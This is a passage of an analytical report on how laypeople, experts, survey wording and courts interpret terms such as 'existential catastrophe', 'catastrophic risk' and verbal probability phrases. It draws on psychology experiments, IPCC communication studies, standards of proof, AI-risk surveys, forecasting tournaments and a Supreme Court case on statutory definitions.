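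In a blog post about the findings, also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) wrote that laypeople's views on how bad extinction would be "may be relatively unstable". Small changes in wording affect answers throughout psychology, but Schubert thought the effects might be especially large here because the questions are hard and most people have not thought much about them. That is plausible, but the experiments did not include questions on another topic for comparison.

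### Permanence, badness and meaning

Most scholarly definitions use permanence to separate existential catastrophes from other global ones. In the deaths-only version, readers have to infer from the death of 100% of the world's population that humanity will not recover, and most participants answered as if the number of deaths mattered more than permanence. Lay readers could also overlook the word "permanently" in a definition, and a sentence explaining that recovery would be impossible might help them notice it. This is an inference, since none of the participants read a definition.

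The word "potential" may cause similar trouble. The Americans in the preliminary study expected that, if humanity avoids extinction, the future will be about as good as the present (an average of 4.48, where 4 means equally good). Those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51). Scholars who write about humanity's potential often have a vastly better future in mind. A reader who expects a future much like the present may understand the phrase "loss of potential" and still picture a much smaller loss than they do.

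Those Americans were also close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence (4.45 on the same kind of scale). Those who thought it gets better were somewhat more likely to call extinction bad. This bears on Cremer and Kemp's complaint that definitions in this field contain moral assumptions, because readers may not share the ones about the value of future people.

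How bad people think an outcome is and what they think "existential catastrophe" means are separate questions. Suppose a participant rates the badness of no catastrophe as 0, of 80% of people dying as 80, and of everyone dying as 100. This participant does not find extinction uniquely bad, because the gap between the first two outcomes (80) is larger than the gap between the last two (20). They may still know exactly what "existential catastrophe" means and correctly exclude a disaster from which humanity recovers. Another participant might rate the same outcomes 0, 10 and 100, which makes extinction uniquely bad, but call both disasters "existential" because both are enormous.

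The reminder could therefore have changed how participants weighed the outcomes without changing what they would call them. To find out, Schubert and colleagues would have had to ask participants, with and without the reminder, whether the 80% catastrophe was an existential catastrophe. The text that participants read called both disasters a "catastrophe" and never used the word "existential". The researchers also deliberately left out existential risks that stop short of extinction, so their results don't show whether lay readers would count a dictatorship as one.

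The sterility version comes closest to testing a case that definitions treat differently. If everyone became sterile, humanity would die out after about a century without anyone being killed. Definitions based on extinction would include this, but a severity threshold that counts only people killed would not. Of the participants who saw this version, 83% in Britain and 92% in America ranked universal sterility as worse than 80% sterility, and no catastrophe as the best outcome. They clearly took extinction seriously even when nobody was killed, but this result doesn't show whether they would call it a "catastrophic risk" under a law that counts deaths.

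### Readers who already know the subject

Even without the utopia version, 86% of the people in the last column of the table found extinction uniquely bad, based on the deaths alone. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through the Effective Altruism Newsletter, which goes to people interested in using evidence to do the most good, and through social media groups about reducing existential risk. The final sample was only 71 people, 14% of them women.

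These participants may have learned to think about the long term through their work or reading, or perhaps people who already see extinction as uniquely bad are the ones who take up the cause. Schubert and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that this judgment may be a key motivator, but comparing two existing groups cannot show which explanation is right. The participants were also not necessarily experts, because the researchers selected them for their priorities and not for their knowledge of law or of the scholarly definitions.

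Still, the large gap between 86% and 23% suggests that people who care a great deal about existential risk think of the lost future without prompting, while most lay readers do not. An author in the first group may find permanence so obvious that a brief mention seems enough.

In both the British and the American experiments, laypeople who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the tempting answers are wrong, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that deliberate thought may lead people to that view. If so, a lawyer who spends days on a definition may form a different impression of it than someone who reads it once in an online survey. But the test measures a person's general tendency to reflect, and nobody in these experiments was assigned to think for longer.

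### Choices between risks

Choices can sometimes reveal people's understanding better than direct questions do. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) examine how people allocate resources to maximise the chance that humanity survives a set of existential risks. This differs from many other decisions because humanity has to survive every risk.

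Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of ending humanity and another, independent risk has a 10% chance. The chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Cutting the larger risk by ten percentage points raises that chance to 54%, while eliminating the smaller one, also a ten-point cut, raises it only to 50%. If the two disasters were equally harmful and humanity could recover from either, their expected harms would add up, and a ten-point cut to either risk would do equal good.

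The best allocation thus depends on whether the disasters are final. In principle, a researcher could describe the same two risks as "existential" to one group and "catastrophic" to another, and see whether the groups divided their resources differently. The results would be hard to interpret, though. Elga and colleagues found that people make poor decisions about existential risks, so an even split might mean that participants didn't realize the disasters were final or that they got the arithmetic wrong.

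### Judges, and research still to come

Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski planned experiments in which real judges, unlike these participants, would have to apply a law. According to the Legal Priorities Project, the judges would decide cases involving catastrophic risk to humanity, in scenarios including pandemics, AI and climate change. Different groups would receive the same cases but different laws. The researchers wanted to learn which laws reduce catastrophic risk most effectively and how likely judges are to intervene in executive branch actions. The organisation listed the experiments among its ongoing research for 2023 but gave no results.

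Such experiments would reveal the effect of a definition only if two groups received laws that were identical except for the definition. If one law had a broader definition and also imposed a stricter duty, either could explain a difference in the rulings. Even with identical duties, a judge might agree that a risk is catastrophic but rule that dealing with it is up to the legislature. So the researchers would have to ask separately whether the risk met the definition and what the court should do about it.

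A larger American project, *The End of the World*, run by the research institute ORI, will use nationally representative surveys and experiments to study public responses to human extinction and to global catastrophic risks that might lead to it. The National Science Foundation is funding it from May 2025 to April 2028. ORI calls the existing literature "scanty" and describes the project as the first systematic study of the issue. The project's stated questions are mostly about perceived risk, the need for action and support for policies. But ORI also plans cognitive interviews, in which people usually explain how they understood a question as they answer it. These could show what lay readers picture when they read a phrase like "global catastrophic risk", and whether they think about recovery.

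## Experiments on numerical thresholds and verbal standards

A definition can limit which risks count by using a word, as SB 53 does with "material", or by stating a probability. Most experiments comparing words with numbers concern other subjects, chiefly court trials, climate reports, medicine leaflets and avalanche forecasts. None of those described here tested "existential risk", "catastrophic risk", "material" or "foreseeable", so applying their results to these terms is an inference.

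### Standards of proof

American courts use three main standards of proof. In most civil cases the plaintiff needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter, and "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, is the strictest. If jurors understand these phrases, they should find the same evidence sufficient less often as the standard rises.

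In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), Kagehiro and Stanton had mock jurors judge a civil case under one of three standards of proof. Some read the standard in the usual legal wording, some as a probability (51%, 71% or 91%), and some in both forms. Stricter standards reduced verdicts for the plaintiff when jurors read only the probability, but not when they read only the legal wording. The combined definitions did not reliably have this effect in the 1985 study, but Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), reports that combined definitions also had the intended effect.

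The review's explanation is that a number comes with a scale whose ends everyone knows. A juror who hears "71%" can tell that the standard is well above even odds and well short of certainty. A juror who hears "clear and convincing" can't place it this way without having heard of the other two standards. The law does not say that the phrase means 71%, though, so the researchers had to pick that figure.

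Later studies mostly support the finding about words. The Legal Watchdog (2018), a legal blog, describes an experiment in which conviction rates did not differ significantly between the three standards when "reasonable doubt" was left undefined. Defining it may not help much either. Ralston, Aimone and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Exploration of Reasonable Doubt*, gave people Wisconsin's definition, West Virginia's very different one, or none, and found that the three groups needed similar amounts of evidence to convict. The researchers suspect that people already have their own idea of reasonable doubt and keep it regardless of the instructions. If readers also have a fixed idea of "catastrophic", defining it in a statute with more words might not change that idea.

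Later results on numbers have been more mixed. In *Determinations of mental retardation*, 139 students decided whether a defendant had an intellectual disability, and putting a number on the standard significantly changed their decisions. But *Reasonable Doubt Instructions* (Au, 2018), an undergraduate thesis with 704 participants, found that people understood and applied a 91% instruction no more consistently than the ordinary wording. The two results are compatible with each other and with Kagehiro and Stanton's. Au tested only one standard, so the study could not show whether numbers help people tell a strict standard from a lenient one, as they had in Kagehiro and Stanton's 1985 study.

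People can also understand a number without applying it. *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability* (Lariviere, 2015) reports that mock jurors set aside the civil standard even when the standard and the evidence were clear and precise. *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions* (McKinlay, 2017) examined whether adding "51%" to "more probable than not" would help 67 law students apply the standard. The evidence made the defendant's liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely, and the students still made mistakes. Perhaps some participants understood the arithmetic but were unwilling to hold a person liable on statistics alone.

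A number meant to explain a verbal standard can also change it slightly. In McKinlay's example, a claim that is 50.01% likely meets the standard of "more probable than not" but falls short of the 51% used to explain it.

Judges in England and Wales tell juries to convict only if they are "sure", but the law does not require absolute certainty. New Law Journal's *How sure is 'sure'?* (2026) reports a survey in which 76% chose "absolutely certain" as the threshold for guilt. It also cites earlier research by the legal scholar Michael Zander, in which about half the public wanted 100% certainty. In *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof*, McKeown, Keane and Stares (2025) questioned 1,152 people eligible for jury service and concluded that judges should always tell jurors what degree of probability justifies a guilty verdict. Replacing one phrase with another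 looks less promising, because the 220 lay people in *Beyond a reasonable doubt* (2026) reported understanding "sure" and the American "firmly convinced" about equally well.

*Legal standards by the numbers*, a survey of judges, found that even they vary widely in the percentages they attach to "probable cause" and "substantial probability". Of the phrases in these studies, "substantial probability" is the closest to the qualitative risk words in a statute. On average, the judges gave "probable cause" nearly the same number as "preponderance of the evidence", although the law defines the two differently.

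### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, expresses uncertainty in seven standard phrases and publishes a table of the probability range each one stands for. The phrases run from "virtually certain" (over 99%) through "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%).

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability that its authors had in mind. One group had no guidance on what the probability phrases meant. A second could open the panel's table of phrases and their numerical ranges at any time. A third saw the official range beside the phrase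 in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range there.

| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers gave estimates too close to the middle of the scale, especially for the extreme phrases. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers in the sentence, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". The table that readers could open with a button helped only a little. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of estimates outside the panel's ranges from 53% to 41%. For "very unlikely", at least half of the readers still gave an average estimate above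 the 10% limit printed in the sentence.

Confusing sentences probably explain only part of the error. To get enough examples of the negative phrases, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, and some of these ended up with a double negative, such as a claim that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not" become more frequent. Anyone who lost track of the negatives would have answered far too high. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

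*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses across 17 languages. In every sample, the public read the panel's statements as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and putting numbers beside the words brought readings closer to the official meanings. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the phrases as the panel did, and 40% did when the numbers were added.

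Budescu also proposes changing the table's cut-offs to match how readers use the phrases. About 40% of British and Australian readings fitted cut-offs derived from how Americans use the phrases, compared with 26% for the panel's own cut-offs. This is sensible for climate reports but would be less useful for existential risk, because the public uses "very unlikely" for a wider range of probabilities than the panel does, and people who discuss very small chances need narrower categories at the bottom of the scale.

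People may respond differently to a verbal probability than to a number, even when they understand the phrase as intended. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that could win 200 pence and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some saw the chance of winning as a number, such as 75%, and others saw one of the IPCC's phrases, such as "likely". At medium and high chances, people who saw phrases asked for less. Even those who translated the phrase into the intended number did this, apparently because they were unsure they had translated it correctly.

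That experiment is weak evidence about existential risk, which usually involves a small chance of a loss. The effect appeared for larger chances of a gain, and Bodenberger and Thommes cite research suggesting that people may dislike unclear odds only in such cases.

### Why readers give one word different numbers

People disagree about what probability words mean even when little is at stake. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, put 29 phrases into everyday sentences about hotels and sports teams, and found that interpretations varied widely among 881 Dutch speakers. Statisticians varied as much as everyone else. In English, "possible" may be the word people interpret most differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people take it to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

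Context also changes the probability readers assign to a word. They adjust their interpretation to fit how common they think the event is, its base rate. Willems and colleagues cite an example from Wallsten and colleagues, in which "likely" suggests a higher chance of June rain in Manchester than in Barcelona. Weber and Hilton found that, with base rates held constant, people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the consequences were worse.

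For existential risk, these two effects work against each other. Human extinction has never happened, so its base rate seems close to zero, which should lower the number a reader attaches to "likely" or "significant". Its extreme severity should raise that number. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger, and the answer could differ between a reader who thinks of extinction and one who thinks of a cyberattack.

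Severity can also change how high people think a threshold should be. LSE's *A vague concept* (2026), on the survey by McKeown and colleagues, says that juries may need to be told that the standard of proof does not vary with the seriousness of the offence. Someone applying a word like "material" may also adjust the threshold for severity, and with better reason, because the word can mean "important enough to matter". On that reading, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction could be material while a one-in-a-million chance of a broken window is not. A reader who takes the word to refer only to likelihood would treat the two alike.

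Budescu and colleagues also point out that vagueness about an event can affect how people read its probability. One of their sentences called a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation very unlikely. Readers might disagree about it because they understand "very unlikely" differently or because they have different ideas of what counts as large. Participants also interpreted "likely" as a higher probability for a loosely described event (the "most extreme" hot nights) than for a precise one (a four-metre rise in sea level). This is only suggestive, because the events differed in other ways, including severity. But "catastrophic" is at least as vague as "large", and a definition that leaves the severity threshold open could make its probability words harder to interpret too.

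### Chances below one per cent

People take the ordinary words for low probabilities to mean much higher probabilities than most estimates of existential risk. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies and finds that "unlikely" means about 20% and "very unlikely" about 12%. The second figure is far below the 33% in the climate experiment, so the setting matters, but it is still above Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for a catastrophe from unaligned AI. Even the largest single risk on Ord's list would therefore count as "very unlikely". Willems and colleagues cite a study in which people put even "impossible" at around 3%, which is thirty times Ord's estimate for climate change.

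Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) write in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* that a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is "unlikely" in normal usage, but they think it might be irresponsible to describe it that way to someone about to cross the slope.

Their study also shows how people read a scale that rises steeply. Avalanche forecasts use five danger levels, which scientists intend to represent exponentially increasing danger. Scottish users of the forecasts read the levels as nearly equal steps, with average estimates of 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84% for the chance that someone crossing a steep slope would trigger an avalanche. Only about one in ten gave estimates that rose by a larger amount at each step. Professional forecasters made similar mistakes, and both groups overestimated the chances. A scale of existential risks would have to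 rise even more steeply, from perhaps one in a million to one in ten, and readers who saw its levels as equal steps would badly misjudge the differences between them.

The closest evidence on small probabilities comes from medicine. European leaflets use "rare" for a side effect that at most 1 in 1,000 patients will have. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) describes a study of 120 people taking statins, in which "rare" produced an average estimate of 18%, compared with 2.1% among people who saw the number instead. Even the lower average is more than twenty times the official maximum of 0.1%, though a few very high answers could account for much of the excess.

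Some of the overestimation may come from the way researchers collect answers. In the 2009 climate experiment, participants moved a cursor along an 11.5-centimetre line, on which 1 in 1,000 is about a tenth of a millimetre from zero. The avalanche survey accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so a person who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to enter either 0 or 1, which is ten times too high. With such tools, researchers cannot tell whether people distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

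The climate panel's vocabulary does not distinguish between probabilities below 1% either, because it calls them all "exceptionally unlikely". Applied to human extinction, the phrase would cover both a 1 in 200 chance, which equals 40 million expected deaths at today's population, and a 1 in a billion chance.

A stated number could separate these cases, but its format would matter. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, note that percentages below 1% need decimals, so a frequency such as "1 in 10,000 people" may be more useful. They warn against comparing frequencies with different denominators, because some readers think "1 in 700" is a greater risk than "1 in 500" when they see the larger number. Using the same denominator for both avoids this. People also tend to find "10 in 200" riskier than "1 in 20", although the two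 are equal. Despite these problems, Schneider and colleagues recommend giving numbers as well as words.

Frequencies are hard to apply to existential risk because nobody can observe 10,000 human histories and count the extinctions, whereas a patient can picture 10,000 people taking the same pill. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that even the IPCC's probabilities fit neither of the two standard accounts of probability, as long-run frequency or as degree of belief, because the panel calculates them with both kinds of statistics. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 for an existential catastrophe would raise the same problem of interpretation, and two assessors who agreed on the arithmetic could still disagree about what the number measures.

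## Surveys that ask about catastrophe in different words

Many surveys have asked people how likely a global catastrophe is, but they describe it in different words. When two surveys get different answers, the cause may be the wording, but it may also be the choice of participants, recent news or the list of possible answers. If a single survey randomly assigns people to different questions, the groups differ only by chance in who they include and what news they have seen. Few surveys on this subject have done that, and some of those that did changed several things at once.

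### AI researchers

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues. The survey took place in autumn 2023, and AI Impacts, the research group that runs it, also ran it in 2016 and 2022. Each researcher saw one of three randomly chosen questions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or time period they specified.

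| Cause and period in the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 5% (149 people) | 5% (1,321 people) | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% (162 people) | 10% (661 people) | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | 5% (655 people) | 14.4% |

The question about loss of control is narrower than the one about AI advances in general. If humanity dies out because people can't control AI, AI advances caused the extinction. But if someone deliberately uses AI to build a weapon that kills everyone, AI advances contributed without anyone losing control of the AI. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high in both years.

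Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between versions, because the 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error implied by the published figures. The medians exaggerate the gap because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%.

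Naming loss of control may have reminded some researchers of a danger that "future AI advances" did not bring to mind. Others may have taken the question to mean "if people can't control AI, how likely is extinction?", and that probability could reasonably be higher. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Almost every researcher also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among possible effects on humanity. The worst option, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a mean of 9%, lower than for any of the three direct questions, though the median was still 5%. One would expect higher probabilities, because this option covers at least as much as extinction and severe disempowerment, and the researchers were assuming that very capable AI would arrive.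 Having to divide 100% among the options may have left less for the worst outcome.

Another pair of questions produced a much larger gap. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and at every occupation by 2116. An occupation is arguably just a set of tasks. Even with random assignment, the 69-year gap can't be attributed to the words "task" and "occupation", because only the task version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation version began with questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

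The survey also varied a definition, which is closer to what a legislature does. Some researchers read a definition of "AI safety research" with a list of examples, and others read the same definition with one more example, about reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no significant difference to how much priority they thought society should give the research (p = 0.56, 1,329 respondents). It may not have changed what they took the term to cover, or it may have changed that without affecting the priority they gave the research.

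The word "disempowerment" makes the headline figure of 5% hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey team wanted to include outcomes that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. AI Impacts warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the survey's 14.4% mean as an estimate of extinction risk, even though it points out that "doom" means different things in different estimates.

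AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its FAQ described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers are three years old and predate much of the progress in AI, so they are better evidence about the effects of wording than about what researchers think today.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a later survey that used almost the same question, but asked a Harvard audience about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges to choose from. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The added word could easily have raised the estimates, since it implies that nothing holds AI development back. But the audience had also chosen to attend a talk on AI and extinction, and they answered more than two years after the AI Impacts survey, so the comparison can't show how much of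 the gap, if any, came from the word.

### A tournament with numerical definitions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided some of these problems by defining its outcomes with numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a "catastrophe" was an event that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" meant the population falling below 5,000.

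Under these definitions, the 4,000 survivors discussed earlier would count as extinct. The Black Death killed perhaps a fifth of humanity but would not count as a catastrophe, because the deaths were spread over decades. A permanent world dictatorship would count as neither extinction nor a catastrophe, unless setting it up killed enough people. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, who led the research, calls both extinction and catastrophe types of "existential catastrophe", although most scholarly definitions exclude disasters from which humanity recovers.

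The participants were specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The table gives their median estimates for the period to 2100. The first two rows are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the last is from Karger's interview.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
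|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Both groups gave lower estimates for extinction than for catastrophe, but the superforecasters' estimate fell by a much larger proportion. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the specialists thought about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction and the superforecasters about 11%. A headline about "catastrophic risk" would therefore make the groups look much closer together than one about "extinction risk".

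Different definitions can't explain the gap within each row, because everyone was estimating the same outcome. A population below 5,000 leaves little room for interpretation, though people could still disagree about when AI has "caused" an extinction. The gap also persisted through months of argument. AI specialists initially put AI-caused extinction at 6% and superforecasters put it at 0.5%, a ratio of 12 that fell only to 8. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, although the tournament paid people for persuasive arguments.

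The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so the short-term results don't show which group to believe either.

A smaller follow-up suggests that the period a question covers strongly affects the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major population declines and very low well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%.

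The two questions differ in both outcome and period, so the separate effects of these differences are unknown. Responses to another question suggest that the period matters. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. A question that stops at 2100 can therefore make two people who roughly agree about the eventual danger look like opposites. The organisers chose these participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap can't be generalised to other experts.

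### Percentages and odds

The tournament's researchers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates of the chance by 2100 were 5% for human extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of unlikely events and their probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

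The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000, although the outcome being forecast was the same. By comparison, replacing "catastrophe" with "extinction" lowered the specialists' median by a factor of about three and the superforecasters' by a factor of nine.

The same people answered both times, so a difference between samples can't explain the difference in answers. But the second survey changed both the examples and the form of the answer. The examples seem to have mattered, because when the researchers later removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such people might be bad at judging small chances or might just mean that the risk is very low.

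Karger gives a similar example from a *New York Times* podcast. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction. Asked whether that meant the risk was zero, she said no, maybe 15%. To a superforecaster, 15% would be an extremely pessimistic answer.

AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own survey. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% is hard to explain. AI researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't. One might expect their estimates to be lower, since they would have had more chance to come across other small probabilities. These points are reasonable, but when Karger gave the interview, nobody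 had tried the list of examples on specialists or superforecasters, so it was unknown how far their estimates would fall.

### Questions for the public

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a small American survey from July 2018 that comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. Some of its 395 participants estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct", and others estimated the chance that humans would "be wiped out". The answers did not differ significantly, so the researcher combined them. The combined medians were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years.

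The write-up does not describe how people were divided between the two wordings or give separate figures for them. A difference too small for the survey to detect could still exist. Both phrases also mean that no humans are left, although "wiped out" perhaps suggests something more violent. The result therefore does not show how people would answer a question about "existential catastrophe", which can leave billions of people alive.

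*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also shows how unreliable comparisons between surveys can be. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked two online samples of more than 200 people each an identically worded question about extinction within 50 years. The median answer was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other, which is 100,000 times lower. Greenberg's participants chose from 18 probabilities, six of them below 1%. In Randle and Eckersley's survey of four countries, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so people who thought the chance was smaller could not answer accurately, as in the avalanche survey.

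*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, by Coleman and colleagues, reports a median American estimate of 5% for extinction this century. The 2018 survey's median for 100 years was also 5%, as was the median in the tournament's public survey before people saw the list of unlikely events. This agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be, because some of the people who said 5% may simply have meant "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

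People's views on priorities may be steadier than their views on how bad extinction would be. Coleman and colleagues report that reasoned arguments did little to change how important people thought preventing extinction was compared with other problems. In the experiments by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, a short reminder about the long-term future changed many people's judgments of how bad extinction would be. The two teams asked different questions of different samples, so their findings are compatible.

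Opinion polls often describe likelihood in words rather than numbers. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely. If "likely" means more than a 50% chance, this is hard to reconcile with the 2% median for AI-caused extinction in the tournament's public survey. But the surveys were three years apart, the tournament's question had a deadline of 2100, and people may think AI could "destroy humanity" without killing everyone.

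In September 2026 the pollster Public First asked 2,064 American adults for *Politico* about the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate.

These answers don't form a single scale, because "almost certain" describes a probability, but "significant", like "material" in California's law, can also mean that a risk matters. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% could sensibly call it significant without thinking it likely. The newspaper also paraphrased the question, so its readers couldn't tell whether the poll gave a deadline or explained what "destroy" meant.

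In 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, while in 2025, 53% thought destruction was likely. The difference doesn't mean worry rose by ten percentage points, because a moderate risk can be much less than a likely one. Worry may well have risen for reasons unrelated to the wording. Four days before the *Politico* poll began, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported a warning from inside a leading AI company that this could happen within a decade.

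### Working back from a probability to a meaning

Suppose one reader thinks human extinction has a 3% chance this century and a permanent world dictatorship a 2% chance. If they think "existential catastrophe" covers both, they will put its probability at 5%. Another reader will give the same answer if they think the term covers only extinction and that extinction has a 5% chance. People with identical definitions can also give very different probabilities, as they did in the tournament.

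A randomised survey would provide better evidence, but its results could still be ambiguous. If people gave a higher probability for "existential catastrophe" than for "extinction", they might be including more outcomes, or the longer phrase might remind them of different causes, as "inability to control" may have done for the AI researchers. If the median answer was the same for both terms, people might think the terms mean the same thing, or they might count the dictatorship as an existential catastrophe but consider it too unlikely to change a round number like 5%.

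A survey could narrow this down by asking each person for the separate probabilities of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent dictatorship, and then for the probability of an "existential catastrophe". Someone who answers 3%, 1%, 2% and then 6% probably includes all three. If their last answer is 3%, they probably mean extinction alone. This works only if people's probabilities add up, and the AI researchers' answers on loss of control give reason to doubt that they do.

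It would be simpler to ask people what they had in mind, as ORI plans to do in its cognitive interviews. AI Impacts held similar interviews while drafting its survey and used them to improve the questions. Interviews with a larger sample could show how many people think of extinction when they read "disempowerment".

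## How readers and courts treat a word that a statute defines

A reader of a statute can treat a definition as completely replacing the word it defines. "Catastrophic risk" is then only a label, and the law would mean the same if the legislature had written "Category A risk" throughout. Or the reader can let the word's usual meaning affect how they read the definition.

Whether a statutory definition replaces a word's ordinary meaning matters most when the definition sets a low severity threshold, as California's does. For example, a law on "catastrophic risk" might cover any risk of seriously injuring more than 50 people. If the definition replaces the ordinary meaning, the law covers the risk of an accident that could put 60 people in hospital for a month. But if the ordinary meaning still counts, a company can argue that the law doesn't apply because nobody would call the accident a catastrophe.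 US Supreme Court decisions offer some support for both views.

### Digital Realty and the word "whistleblower"

Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a property company. By his account, the company fired him shortly after he told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law that forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers. But the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Somers had told only his employer.

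In everyday English, an employee who reports wrongdoing to the boss can be a whistleblower. One clause of the Act also seemed to help Somers, because it protected disclosures that an earlier law requires or protects, including reports made inside a company. A federal appeals court accepted this argument, and the SEC had adopted a rule to the same effect.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), all nine justices ruled against Somers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion held that courts must follow an explicit definition even when it differs from the word's ordinary meaning. Under that definition, the clause Somers relied on still protected people who reported to both the SEC and their employer. The definition also suited the law's main purpose of getting people to report what they knew to the SEC.

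### Bond and the words "chemical weapon"

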